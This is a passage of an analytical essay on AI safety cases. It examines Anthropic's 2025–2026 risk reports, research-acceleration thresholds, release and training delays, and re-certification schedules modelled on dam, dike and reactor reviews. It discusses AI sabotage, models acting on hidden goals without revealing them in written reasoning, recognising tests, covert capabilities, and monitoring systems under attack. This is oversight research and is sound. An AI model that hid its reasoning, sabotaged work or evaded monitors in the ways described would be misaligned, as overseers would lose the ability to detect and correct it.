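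Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It corrected its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons upwards, to "low". The danger was probably limited because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists these classifiers among the main protections against this threat, so for eleven months the company assessed its risk with a false belief about one of its safeguards.

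The missing indicator was coverage, the share of the model's answers that the classifiers checked. Every answer should have a matching classifier decision, so a company can count both and look for a gap. If the 133 million unchecked conversations were spread evenly over the eleven months, a daily count would have revealed about 400,000 of them on the first day. Better classifiers would not have helped, and neither would more tests of how many attacks they stop, because testers would have run those tests where the classifiers were on.

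The count has to come from a source that includes every route to the model, such as the records of computing use. If engineers compile it from a list of products, they will miss any route that isn't on the list, and a contractor platform could easily be left off. A second check is to send a harmless message that the classifier should always block through each route every day. This would catch a classifier that records decisions without enforcing them, though only on routes that somebody knows about. Both checks take little effort, and either would probably have found the gap within days.

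### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Coverage is easy to measure once someone thinks to do so. The speed of research is much harder to measure, and Anthropic had to judge its own in the second half of 2026.

Anthropic worries that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that every other danger arrives before anyone has prepared for it. Its July 2026 policy sets a threshold for this speedup, which can be reached in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities advance as much in one year as they previously would have in two.

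For the second way, Anthropic compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it had seen, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. Automated research, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

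The policy applies when the company observes or expects such a doubling. Including expected doublings gives the company lead time, because benchmarks show faster progress only after somebody has done the research, trained the model and tested it. A company that waited to observe a doubling would learn of it months late. However, an expectation is harder for an outsider to check than a measurement.

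In the public version of its August risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less definite in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

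METR, the outside research group, had access to the private version. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

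Nobody can measure the speed of research to within 1.5%, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a separate METR assessment from October, which put progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. With errors that large, a company's estimate could stay just under a threshold of two for a long time while the true rate was above it.

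A cautious company could act when the top of the range reaches two. In METR's estimate, the top is 1.5 times the central estimate, so the company would act when the central estimate reached about 1.3. This is a proposal, but Anthropic's policy also states that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses.

The next steps came in Anthropic's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions of a warning in these filings. On 26 October the company warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall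 rate of progress, though it had not observed the doubling in current models. A day earlier, its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the whole company. It is still unclear whether the November decision came early or late. If the doubling still lay ahead, the word "expect" had its intended effect of prompting a decision before the threshold was crossed. If the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, which METR thought plausible, the decision came almost four months after that date. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) goes further and argues from METR's October assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though Cotra had not seen the unredacted evidence.

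Few outsiders have the evidence to settle the matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence needed for a decision based on expectation. Concern about speeding up other developers is a fair reason to keep the details private, but Anthropic could still publish the date and range of each forecast, and later its error, without explaining the research behind it.

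Anthropic also had not finished working out its response when it declared the threshold met. Its policy lists measures for this threshold, including ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical AI development, and tests of whether its own staff can find more jailbreaks than outside bounty hunters. But in the filing that made this declaration, as Zinner quotes it, the company was still "evaluating the implications". Peck would have wanted that evaluation finished before the threshold was met.

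### What Anthropic held back in November

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays. The delays cover different things, though news reports partly merged them.

| Measure | What it holds back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until the classifiers against misuse improve |
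| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model, the first and largest stage of its training | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Limited internal use | Full use of one frontier model inside the company | While staff tested it further and strengthened monitoring |
| Waiting period | Use of each model that advances the frontier in research on more capable ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

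*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the release pause followed a finding that the misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. The six-week delay in that headline applies to pretraining the next model, not to the release, according to Amodei's statement as reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Its main purpose is to give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment.

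Amodei described the training delay as proactive and not a reaction to any incident (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

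These responses are real and expensive, but they would be stronger triggers with numerical thresholds. "Until the classifiers improve" could become "until attackers who know how the classifier works need at least 40 hours to get past it", and the standard for resuming training in January could take a similar form. Otherwise, people will have to judge whether progress is satisfactory while under pressure to ship a release that is already late.

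The training delay also doesn't restrict research with existing models. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The 14-day waiting period would do more if the company kept to it throughout, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks in the same model. These figures are forecasts of something that has never happened, so the comparison between the two measures is more useful than the number of days.

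A waiting period also gives monitors time to find problems before a new model starts to shape the next one. Fourteen days is short, because Anthropic once took about three months to notice that a model had reached a real system. Amodei has proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and 90 days would barely have been long enough in that case.

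## Scheduling re-certification

Re-certification is a new decision, based on current evidence, about whether a safety case still holds. A trigger responds only to changes that somebody is measuring, so the people responsible for a safety case also need a date by which they must review the whole case, including the parts that nobody thought to monitor.

A schedule for re-certification needs an expiry date, a list of events that bring the review forward, and a rule for what happens if the review is late or the case fails it. For example, the certificate from the British test for older cars lasts a year, and without a valid one the owner may drive the car on the road only to a garage or a test. The permission ends automatically, so nobody has to show that the car has become dangerous. Most AI developers' schedules have dates, and some list events, but they rarely have a rule that ends permission.

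### Matching the old case and meeting today's knowledge

A reviewer can check whether a system still matches its safety case, and whether that case would convince someone who knows what experts know today. French nuclear law requires both checks. The operator first compares the plant with the rules that already apply to it, then reassesses its safety using newer standards, research and experience from other plants.

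A system can pass one of these checks and fail the other. During the eleven months when Anthropic's classifiers were off for its contractors, the system did not match the company's account of it, however good the classifiers were. A safeguard that nobody has altered still matches its safety case, even if attackers found a way around it last month.

Checking for a match mostly involves comparing records, and a company can automate much of it. Reassessing the argument takes longer and needs people who are willing to question it. Before 2017, dam inspectors in the United States did a lot of checking but too little reassessment.

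### What the reviews missed at Oroville Dam

Oroville Dam in California is the tallest in the United States. On 7 February 2017, part of the concrete chute that carries surplus water away from its reservoir broke up. Within days, water flowed over the emergency spillway for the first time. About 180,000 people had to evacuate, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses the dam.

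Trojanowski, Rigbey and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Forensic Team Report*, explain that water got through cracks and joints in the chute's slab and pushed the slab up from below. The same chute had carried about three times as much water in 1997 without failing, so its record of safe use was a poor guide to whether it would fail later.

Before the accident, FERC's staff inspected the dam every year, and independent consultants reported on its safety every five years. The California Department of Water Resources' *Oroville Level 2 Risk Analysis Public Summary* describes a later study that supported the tenth of these reports, so there had been nine before it. Engineers had also held sessions between 2004 and 2014 to work out how the dam might fail, and a panel convened by FERC (2018) examined those sessions after the accident.

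KQED reported during the inquiry that the forensic investigators had found no sign that anyone had compared the chute's original design with current practice since it was built. They thought such a comparison would probably have exposed the problem. Engineers had noticed the cracks and the water flowing from the drains under the slab soon after the chute was finished, but came to regard both as normal.

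Nine independent reviews, each with a 50% chance of finding a flaw, would all miss it only about once in 500 times. But if every reviewer accepts the original design as sound, the ninth review adds almost nothing to the first. An AI developer that repeats the same tests every quarter has the same problem.

The Independent Forensic Team (2018) found no single root cause and attributed the accident to physical, human, organisational and industry factors. SEJ's *Final Verdict On Oroville Dam* (2018) quotes the team's conclusion that the slab's failure, "although inevitable, was unexpected". Such judgements are easier to make in hindsight, and one accident cannot show how many other flaws the five-yearly reviews had caught. The accident is still good evidence that reviewers need to revisit the original design from time to time.

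### Reviews of dams, dikes and reactors

The rules on independent dam inspections had hardly changed since 1981, according to the Federal Register's *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022). After Oroville, FERC kept the five-year interval but began alternating between two kinds of review. A periodic inspection concentrates on the dam's performance over the past five years. A comprehensive assessment also reviews the design, the construction history and the original calculations, and includes a risk analysis.

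Under eCFR's *Review, Inspection, and Assessment by Independent Consultant* (2022), consultants doing a comprehensive assessment must judge whether the old flood and earthquake calculations fit current engineering practice, and redo them where necessary. If they disagree with an analysis, or cannot review it, they must recommend a new one. They cannot have worked for the dam's owner in the previous two years. Nobody may review their own earlier work, and the report must record any dissent among the lead consultants.

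The next deadline is counted from the date the last comprehensive report was due, so a late report doesn't postpone the next one. According to LexBlog, a legal commentary site, FERC may demand an early comprehensive assessment after a safety incident, an earthquake or an unprecedented flood.

If the consultants find a fault, the owner has 60 days to submit a plan. The owner may propose doing nothing, but must justify this in detail. FERC can fine an owner who disobeys its orders, stop the dam from generating power or revoke its licence, according to eCFR's *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (1981). An order takes effect immediately, and an owner who asks FERC to suspend it must explain why the suspension would not endanger anyone.

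Under the new system, dams already in the programme may not have a first comprehensive assessment until the end of 2038, almost 22 years after the Oroville failure, unless FERC asks for one sooner.

Dutch law gives each stretch of dike in the country's main flood defences a maximum yearly chance of flooding, and a stricter warning value that is usually about a third of the maximum. The authority that manages the dike assesses it using water level and wave data from the national government, and a national inspectorate checks the result. Parliament lengthened the interval between assessments from five years to six and then, in 2017, to twelve.

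The warning value gives the Dutch time to strengthen a dike before it becomes unacceptable. A dike that fails its assessment stays in place, because removing it would make things worse, and is queued for reinforcement. In the round that ended in 2011, about a third of the length of the main defences failed. The government aims to bring all the main defences up to the current standards by 2050.

Nuclear regulators generally require a periodic safety review every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide divides the review into 14 subjects, including plant design, ageing, outside hazards and staff organisation. The operator carries out the review and the regulator examines it. In France the operating licence has no fixed end date, but the regulator can attach conditions to continued operation or suspend it.

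| | US licensed dams | Dutch flood defences | French nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 5 years, with a deeper review every 10 | 12 years | 10 years |
| Who does the review | Independent consultants | The authority that manages the dike | The operator |
| Who checks it | FERC | National inspectorate | Nuclear regulator |
| New hazard estimates | Consultants re-examine the old calculations | Government supplies updated water levels and waves | Operator reassesses hazards using current knowledge |
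| If the structure fails | Repair plan, fines, an order to stop generating, or loss of licence | Reinforcement while the dike stays in use | Required improvements, or suspension |

A review that finds a problem helps only if the repair is made in time. In December 1999, a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in south-west France. The operator, EDF, had concluded the year before that the sea wall needed raising, but had postponed the work. The reactors shut down safely, but the flood disabled some safety equipment.

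In all of these systems, a late review does not automatically shut anything down. The systems rely on regulators who can order a repair or, except for dikes, a shutdown. AI developers face much weaker regulators, so an expiry date that takes effect without a regulator would be more useful to them than to a dam owner.

### Anthropic's timetable

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as current. Anthropic may publish its risk reports up to 30 days after their coverage date and up to six months apart.

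A report can therefore be about seven months old just before its successor replaces it. By then, a risk that doubles every six months will be 2.2 times what the report described, and one that doubles every three months will be five times as high.

Outside reviews take longer still. Anthropic asks its external reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after the report's coverage date of 15 July. A quicker review of so much private data might have been much less informative. But when the review came out, Anthropic was within days of releasing a newer model than the July models it covered.

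Anthropic also promises an analysis between reports when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It promises to publish one within 30 days if it decides that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

Both of these events concern new models. Anthropic has no similar deadline for announcing that it has found a mistake in an existing report. It commits to keeping its safeguards as described or reporting noteworthy deviations, but generally in the next risk report. The gap in its classifiers lasted until April, and the February verdict stood until Anthropic downgraded it in August, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report*. By contrast, a dam owner who discovers a condition that may affect safety, including "unusual instrumentation readings",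 has to tell FERC as soon as practicable, preferably within 72 hours.

The criteria can also change between reviews. Anthropic's August report covers revised thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The latest revision of the research threshold took effect on 8 July, a week before the coverage date. It clarified that the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing overall, even if AI has made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. This may be reasonable, since Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. But a reviewer should still apply both the old and new criteria, so that readers can tell whether the system or the standard has changed.

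The policy has no stated penalty for a late report, though Anthropic commissions an outside check of its procedures about once a year. GovAI points out that Anthropic could justify deployment even after concluding that a risk is unacceptably high, and thinks this would attract less attention than breaking a promise to pause. If the justification depends heavily on what other developers are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report.

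External review is compulsory when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic declared in November that it had met this threshold, but it based the declaration on future models, so it is unclear whether the next report now requires external review.

### Other rules for AI developers

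The EU code of practice has the most detailed rules for updating a safety argument. Developers who sign it must update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to think something has materially undermined their reasons for accepting the model's risks. New tools, a serious incident or evidence that the tests were misleading could each do this. If developers deliberately change the model in a way that calls for an update, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

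The code also calls for a new report at least every six months on a developer's most capable models, with exceptions that include models unchanged since the last report. This exception is reasonable as a rule about paperwork, but it comes close to assuming that deployment conditions stay the same as long as the model does. The duty to respond to undermined reasons covers outside changes in principle, but it depends on the developer noticing them, while a fixed date would prompt a review either way.

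California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year and publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. GovAI describes these summaries as quarterly, although the law lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

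The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a reassessment when a change in deployment makes an earlier report on capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". Such changes include letting customers fine-tune a model or releasing its weights. Google makes a further assessment when a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Neither company sets an expiry date for the assessment of an unchanged model.

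| Rules | Regular date | What brings an update forward | If it is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Risk report every 3–6 months | A significantly more capable or riskier model | No stated penalty |
| EU code of practice | Framework yearly, and reports on the most capable models every 6 months, with exceptions | Anything that materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | The Commission can use its powers under the AI Act, including fines |
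| California's SB 53 | Framework yearly, and summaries on internal use every 3 months or on another reasonable schedule | A new or substantially modified model | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Framework yearly | A new or substantially modified model | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| OpenAI's framework | Framework yearly | A new frontier model, or a significant change in deployment | No stated penalty |
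| Google's framework | None for an unchanged model | New capabilities or materially better performance | No stated penalty |

None of these rules ends a developer's permission to run an existing model because its risk assessment is too old. Several can delay a new or modified model, such as Google's safety-case requirement and the EU code's rule on modified models. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act, but this doesn't happen automatically. Otherwise, a developer that misses a deadline still has to produce the overdue document, and may also be fined in California or New York.

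Anthropic's pause on new releases in November has the same limit. Customers can keep using the models already released, and their deployment conditions are also changing.

### How long a case can last

An author can calculate an expiry date from three estimates. Let A be the acceptable chance of failure for the whole period, p the risk in the first month and r the factor by which the risk grows each month. If the risks are small, the total after N months is roughly the sum of the monthly risks:

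p × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(N−1)) = p × (r^N − 1)/(r − 1)

Setting this equal to A gives the longest period the case can cover:

N = ln(1 + (A/p) × (r − 1))/ln r

If the risk is constant, N is simply A/p. If it doubles every D months, r is 2^(1/D).

The imaginary company with the free chatbot has a limit of 2% and a risk of 0.1% in the first month.

| How the risk changes | Longest period, in whole months | Chance of a failure in that period | Risk in the last month |
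|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 20 | 2.0% | 0.10% |
| Doubles every year | 13 | 1.9% | 0.20% |
| Doubles every six months | 10 | 1.8% | 0.28% |
| Doubles every three months | 7 | 1.5% | 0.40% |

If the risk doubles every six months, a company that assumes it is constant and renews its safety case after 20 months runs a 7.2% chance of failure. Averaging over the growth rates its staff consider possible, weighted as before, also gives a renewal interval of ten months. If the risk doubles every three months, which is unlikely, the chance of failure over those ten months is 3.4%.

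Stronger safeguards extend the period less when risk is growing. If the risk is constant, halving it doubles the period from 20 months to 40. If the risk doubles every six months, halving its starting level extends the period only from 10 months to 15. The extension is always shorter than one doubling time, because the risk is back to its old level after one doubling.

The period must start on the coverage date because the 0.1% estimate describes the system on that day. If the company takes a month to publish the case, it has nine months left. If an independent review takes three months and putting new restrictions in place takes one more, the company must begin the review by the end of the sixth month. If the risk doubles every three months, it must begin by the end of the third, and it would spend more time on each review and the resulting restrictions than it spent between reviews.

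### Whether each renewal should bring a fresh allowance

When the ten months end without a failure, the company will probably ask for another 2%. A reasonable argument for granting it is that the risk in those ten months is over, so the board has to decide only whether the benefits of the next period justify its risks. The Dutch standard likewise allows a dike the same maximum chance of flooding every year, even after it has held for ten years.

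Largely the same public bears the risk in every period, so the risk accumulates. Over a decade, twelve ten-month periods that each allow a 2% chance of serious failure give a 21.5% chance of at least one. By approving each period separately, a board could accept a total risk it would have refused at the start.

Renewing without reducing the risk is worse. Suppose the company keeps the same safeguards while the risk doubles every six months. The first allowance lasts ten months, but the next three last only four, three and two months. After 19 months the company has used four allowances and run a total risk of 6.3%. Shrinking periods are a useful warning that a company is renewing its certification without reducing the risk.

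As a compromise, we propose that the board set two limits on total risk. These could be 2% for each period and 5% for the whole time the company offers the product. If the company brought the monthly risk back to 0.1% at every renewal, the 5% limit would cover fewer than three ten-month periods. The board could raise that limit later, but it would have to do so openly, after seeing the total risk.

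A quiet period may also justify a lower estimate of the risk. It is fairly weak evidence here, because even a company whose risk doubled every six months would have a 98% chance of getting through the first ten months without a serious failure. A company that lowers its estimate should show how it did so.

### The cost of frequent reviews

Frequent reviews can be less thorough, which limits how far a developer can respond to uncertain growth by reviewing more often. Anthropic's first policy called for testing every three months, and in 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. The extra days had let the testers do better work. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones and left them less time to improve their methods.

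The company's explanation for doubling a deadline it had missed is plausible, even if it invites cynicism. Oroville supports it, since more inspections of the usual kind would probably not have found the flaw. A review reduces risk only if it finds something and somebody acts on it. Reviews also take time from the few people able to do them, who might otherwise be repairing safeguards.

The company could save some of this effort by using two kinds of review, as is done for dams. Every month, it could check that the system still matches its case by comparing the model version, tools, users and classifier coverage with those on record. It could then do the full reassessment only once per period, with at least one reviewer who did not work on the previous case and some tests that nobody has used before.

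Outside evaluators who work inside the company could also shorten the full review, because they would already know the system. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who are meant to have employee-like access, and proposes that the law require them. Evaluators who stay for years may come to see strange readings as normal, as the engineers at Oroville did, so a company would need to replace some of them regularly.

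### Writing the expiry rule

The imaginary company's rule might read: "This case describes the system on 1 January 2027 and expires on 31 October 2027. An independent review begins by 1 July. If the board has not approved a new case by 31 October, we will limit cyber questions to vetted customers until it does." The same restriction would apply if the case failed its review before 31 October.

The company should also list the events that start a review at once, including a change of model, a new tool, a trigger and a serious incident. The list should also include the discovery that a claim in the current case was false, even if the company has already repaired the fault, because other claims may have relied on the false one.

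If certification lapses automatically at the deadline, the company cannot carry on as before while a slow review continues. This gives it a strong reason to finish, but it may also press the reviewers to approve a weak case on the last day. A single one-month extension would relieve some of this pressure, provided that somebody outside the product team grants it and the company explains in writing why the extra month is safe. Even with an extension, the following deadline should stay the same, as it does for dams.

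The company has to be able to put the restriction in place safely. A hospital may depend on the model, so switching it off overnight could itself cause harm. Returning to an older model may also be unsafe, because attackers have had longer to study it and its safety case may have expired.

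## Judging a finished case: Anthropic's risk reports of 2025 and 2026

An outsider reading a finished safety case has to decide whether to believe it, usually with little time and only part of the evidence. Anthropic's risk reports are good for practising this. The company published three between October 2025 and August 2026, and METR has reviewed at least part of each.

### Eight questions for an assessor

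Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety", in which writing a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that only confirms the case's own argument. An assessor can guard against this by asking questions that a weak case would fail. The checklist below is a proposal based on the earlier steps, from listing assumptions to re-certification.

1. Which system, uses and dates does the conclusion cover, and when does it expire?
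2. How much risk would be too much? The limit should be clear enough that a bad result could exceed it.
3. What does the case assume will stay the same, and who is watching for signs of change?
4. Would the evidence have looked different if the claim were false?
5. If the case relies on a trend or on experience with earlier models, how well has that reasoning predicted new models in the past?
6. How much error and change could the conclusion survive, and what evidence supports that margin?
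7. What finding would withdraw the conclusion, and what would the developer then have to do?
8. Which outsiders have checked the most important evidence, and were they free to publish a disagreement?

An assessor shouldn't combine the answers into a score. A case can have an expiry date, a wide margin and a full set of triggers, and still be worthless if its main test would have given the same result for a dangerous model.

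### The pilot report and its scope

Anthropic (2025) called its first risk report a pilot. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents the exercise as practice for duties that the company's policy might later impose. The report assesses the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways its developer did not intend and so contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was "very low but not negligible" for its model Claude Opus 4.

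The argument has three main claims. Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide what it had done on such tasks, even when testers asked it to. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that were consistent across conversations. Anthropic then assessed how far these factors and its own safeguards reduced the risk from each of nine routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or slanting the information that reaches government leaders.

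Anthropic mostly used evidence from before 20 August 2025 and finished the report on 26 October. It expected to release more models, so it wrote a "scope of applicability" setting out when the report's conclusion would also cover them. The scope lists 13 claims that the conclusion depends on and gives examples of what would cast doubt on each claim. The table gives shortened versions of six of the claims.

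| The conclusion depends on | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|
| An alignment audit of every widely used model | Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model, even inside the company |
| No new abilities that could defeat the audit | Reasoning that improves on Opus 4 by at least three months of early-2025 progress |
| Tests that can detect an ability to deceive | A new method that more than halves the failure rate Opus 4 had on a test of sabotage skills |
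| Gradual progress between models | Five times as much reinforcement learning as the last covered model, or gains worth five times the computing power |
| Staff who can see what the model does | A risky use where fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of its behaviour |
| No government that relies heavily on Claude for major decisions | A credible report that a government using Claude relies on any language model in this way |

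This is close to the table of assumptions and signs that a safety-case author should write anyway, and several of the signs are quantified. A validity condition is of little use if it never excludes anything. Before the report was published, Anthropic applied the scope to its own products and judged that it covered Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's newest models.

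The scope does less to limit how long the conclusion applies. Most of its conditions concern new models, so the conclusion could cover an unchanged Opus 4 for years. Better attackers matter less to the conclusion because the report excludes deliberate misuse, but customers can still give the same model more access and responsibility. Anthropic acknowledges that customers can connect Claude to whatever they like and will not always tell the company, so Anthropic may never see some of the signs on its list.

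The condition on gradual progress also compares each model with the one before it. Two successive models could each have four times as much reinforcement learning as their predecessor, a sixteenfold increase overall, without either reaching the fivefold limit. The condition on reasoning would probably catch them, because it always compares a new model with Opus 4. A fixed baseline is safer for any case that has to cover a series of models.

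If one of the conditions fails, Anthropic regards the conclusion as doubtful until it has investigated further. For larger changes, it expects to revise and re-approve the whole report, but it sets no deadline for the revision and no restrictions in the meantime. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were already on sale when Anthropic found that they fell outside the report's scope. This is forgivable in a pilot, since the company's policy did not yet require such a report for Opus 4, but a developer could not run a binding safety case this way.

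The pilot has no numerical limit on risk either. Anthropic says it did not understand the nine routes well enough to agree on a precise probability. The allowance of three months' progress is a kind of time margin, but nobody has shown how much the risk would rise before a model used it up.

### METR's response to the pilot

METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, that the risk from other models in scope, including Opus 4.1, would be low, and that Anthropic's reasoning on both points was sufficient. The final review listed nine minor issues and three significant ones, down from 17 and six in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the earlier ones.

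METR disagreed most with Anthropic's argument that a model with dangerous goals would reveal them in its written reasoning. METR thought a model might act on such goals almost by instinct, without writing anything down, and might recognise a test in the same way. It considered this unlikely for Opus 4, given its limited abilities, but the objection would be stronger for a more capable model.

METR's most useful contribution may have been a questionnaire in which it listed the assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, pressure that could make the reasoning less trustworthy. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report. An assessor could not have found this error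 by reading the argument alone.

METR was less able to check Anthropic's claim that progress had been gradual. Anthropic supported this claim partly with an estimate of how much more effective compute it had used for Opus 4 than for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR saw the estimate but could not directly verify it, and Anthropic removed it from the public version. METR also recommended that Anthropic make more frequent predictions of how its models will perform. A record of these predictions would show how far experience with one model can be relied on when judging the next.

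### A survey of 16 employees

The February 2026 report covers all of Anthropic's models, including those it uses only internally. This is an improvement for conditions that change, because the company has to reconsider its old models along with the new ones. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company "much more promising" for judging misalignment than assessments of one model at release.

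The February report covers the risk that AI could automate research and so speed up the development of dangerous technologies. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It argued that Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate AI research, the field the company understands best. Because it treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, it concluded that the risk was low in all of them for the time being.

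Models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Asking about the near future and better tools was a good idea because it allows for some of the change that a test on a single day would miss.

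The answer options were not nearly as good. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen that answer, the survey could not have supported a rating of "very low".

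Five of them chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had come to think less of the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But following up only the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and in its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this person as a "no".

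The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. It began by telling employees that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubts that people can judge such things well, because its own experiments had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from developers about how AI affects their work.

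The argument had gaps that a better survey would not have fixed. METR noted that AI could speed up research enormously without automating all of it, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction. Anthropic's threshold for faster research now covers this possibility, and the August report estimates the acceleration. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an explicit argument for it.

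METR judged the evidence inadequate and thought it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating a key field of research.

This fault is significant even though the conclusion was correct, because the survey could have given the same reassuring result for a much more capable model. It therefore fails the checklist's question about whether the evidence would have looked different. The public record that helped persuade METR also did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Evidence that takes months of public use to collect cannot justify starting a deployment, though it can justify continuing one.

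The forecast also did not extend to the next report. Even if the employees answered on the last day of February, the three months it covered ended in late May, more than six weeks before the next report's coverage date. Meanwhile, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the February section nor METR's review applies to it.

Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for that model in April, without waiting for the next full report. Three days later it corrected the document and listed the corrections at the front. One correction clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. An assessor should give Anthropic credit for listing these corrections, because a developer that hides small corrections is unlikely to disclose large ones.

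The February section also states that Anthropic's risk reports would have to become more comprehensive if the company became less confident that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. This only partly answers the question about withdrawing a conclusion, because Anthropic promises more analysis but no restriction on the model.

### The August argument about misalignment

The report of August 2026 runs to 186 pages. Its argument about misalignment is more formal than its treatment of the other dangers, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, observes. Anthropic makes eight main claims, which come to roughly this:

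- **Ability:** the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- **Misalignment:** the expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic knows about is low. Severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is "very unlikely". The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
- **Safeguards:** they are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the hidden, pervasive kind.
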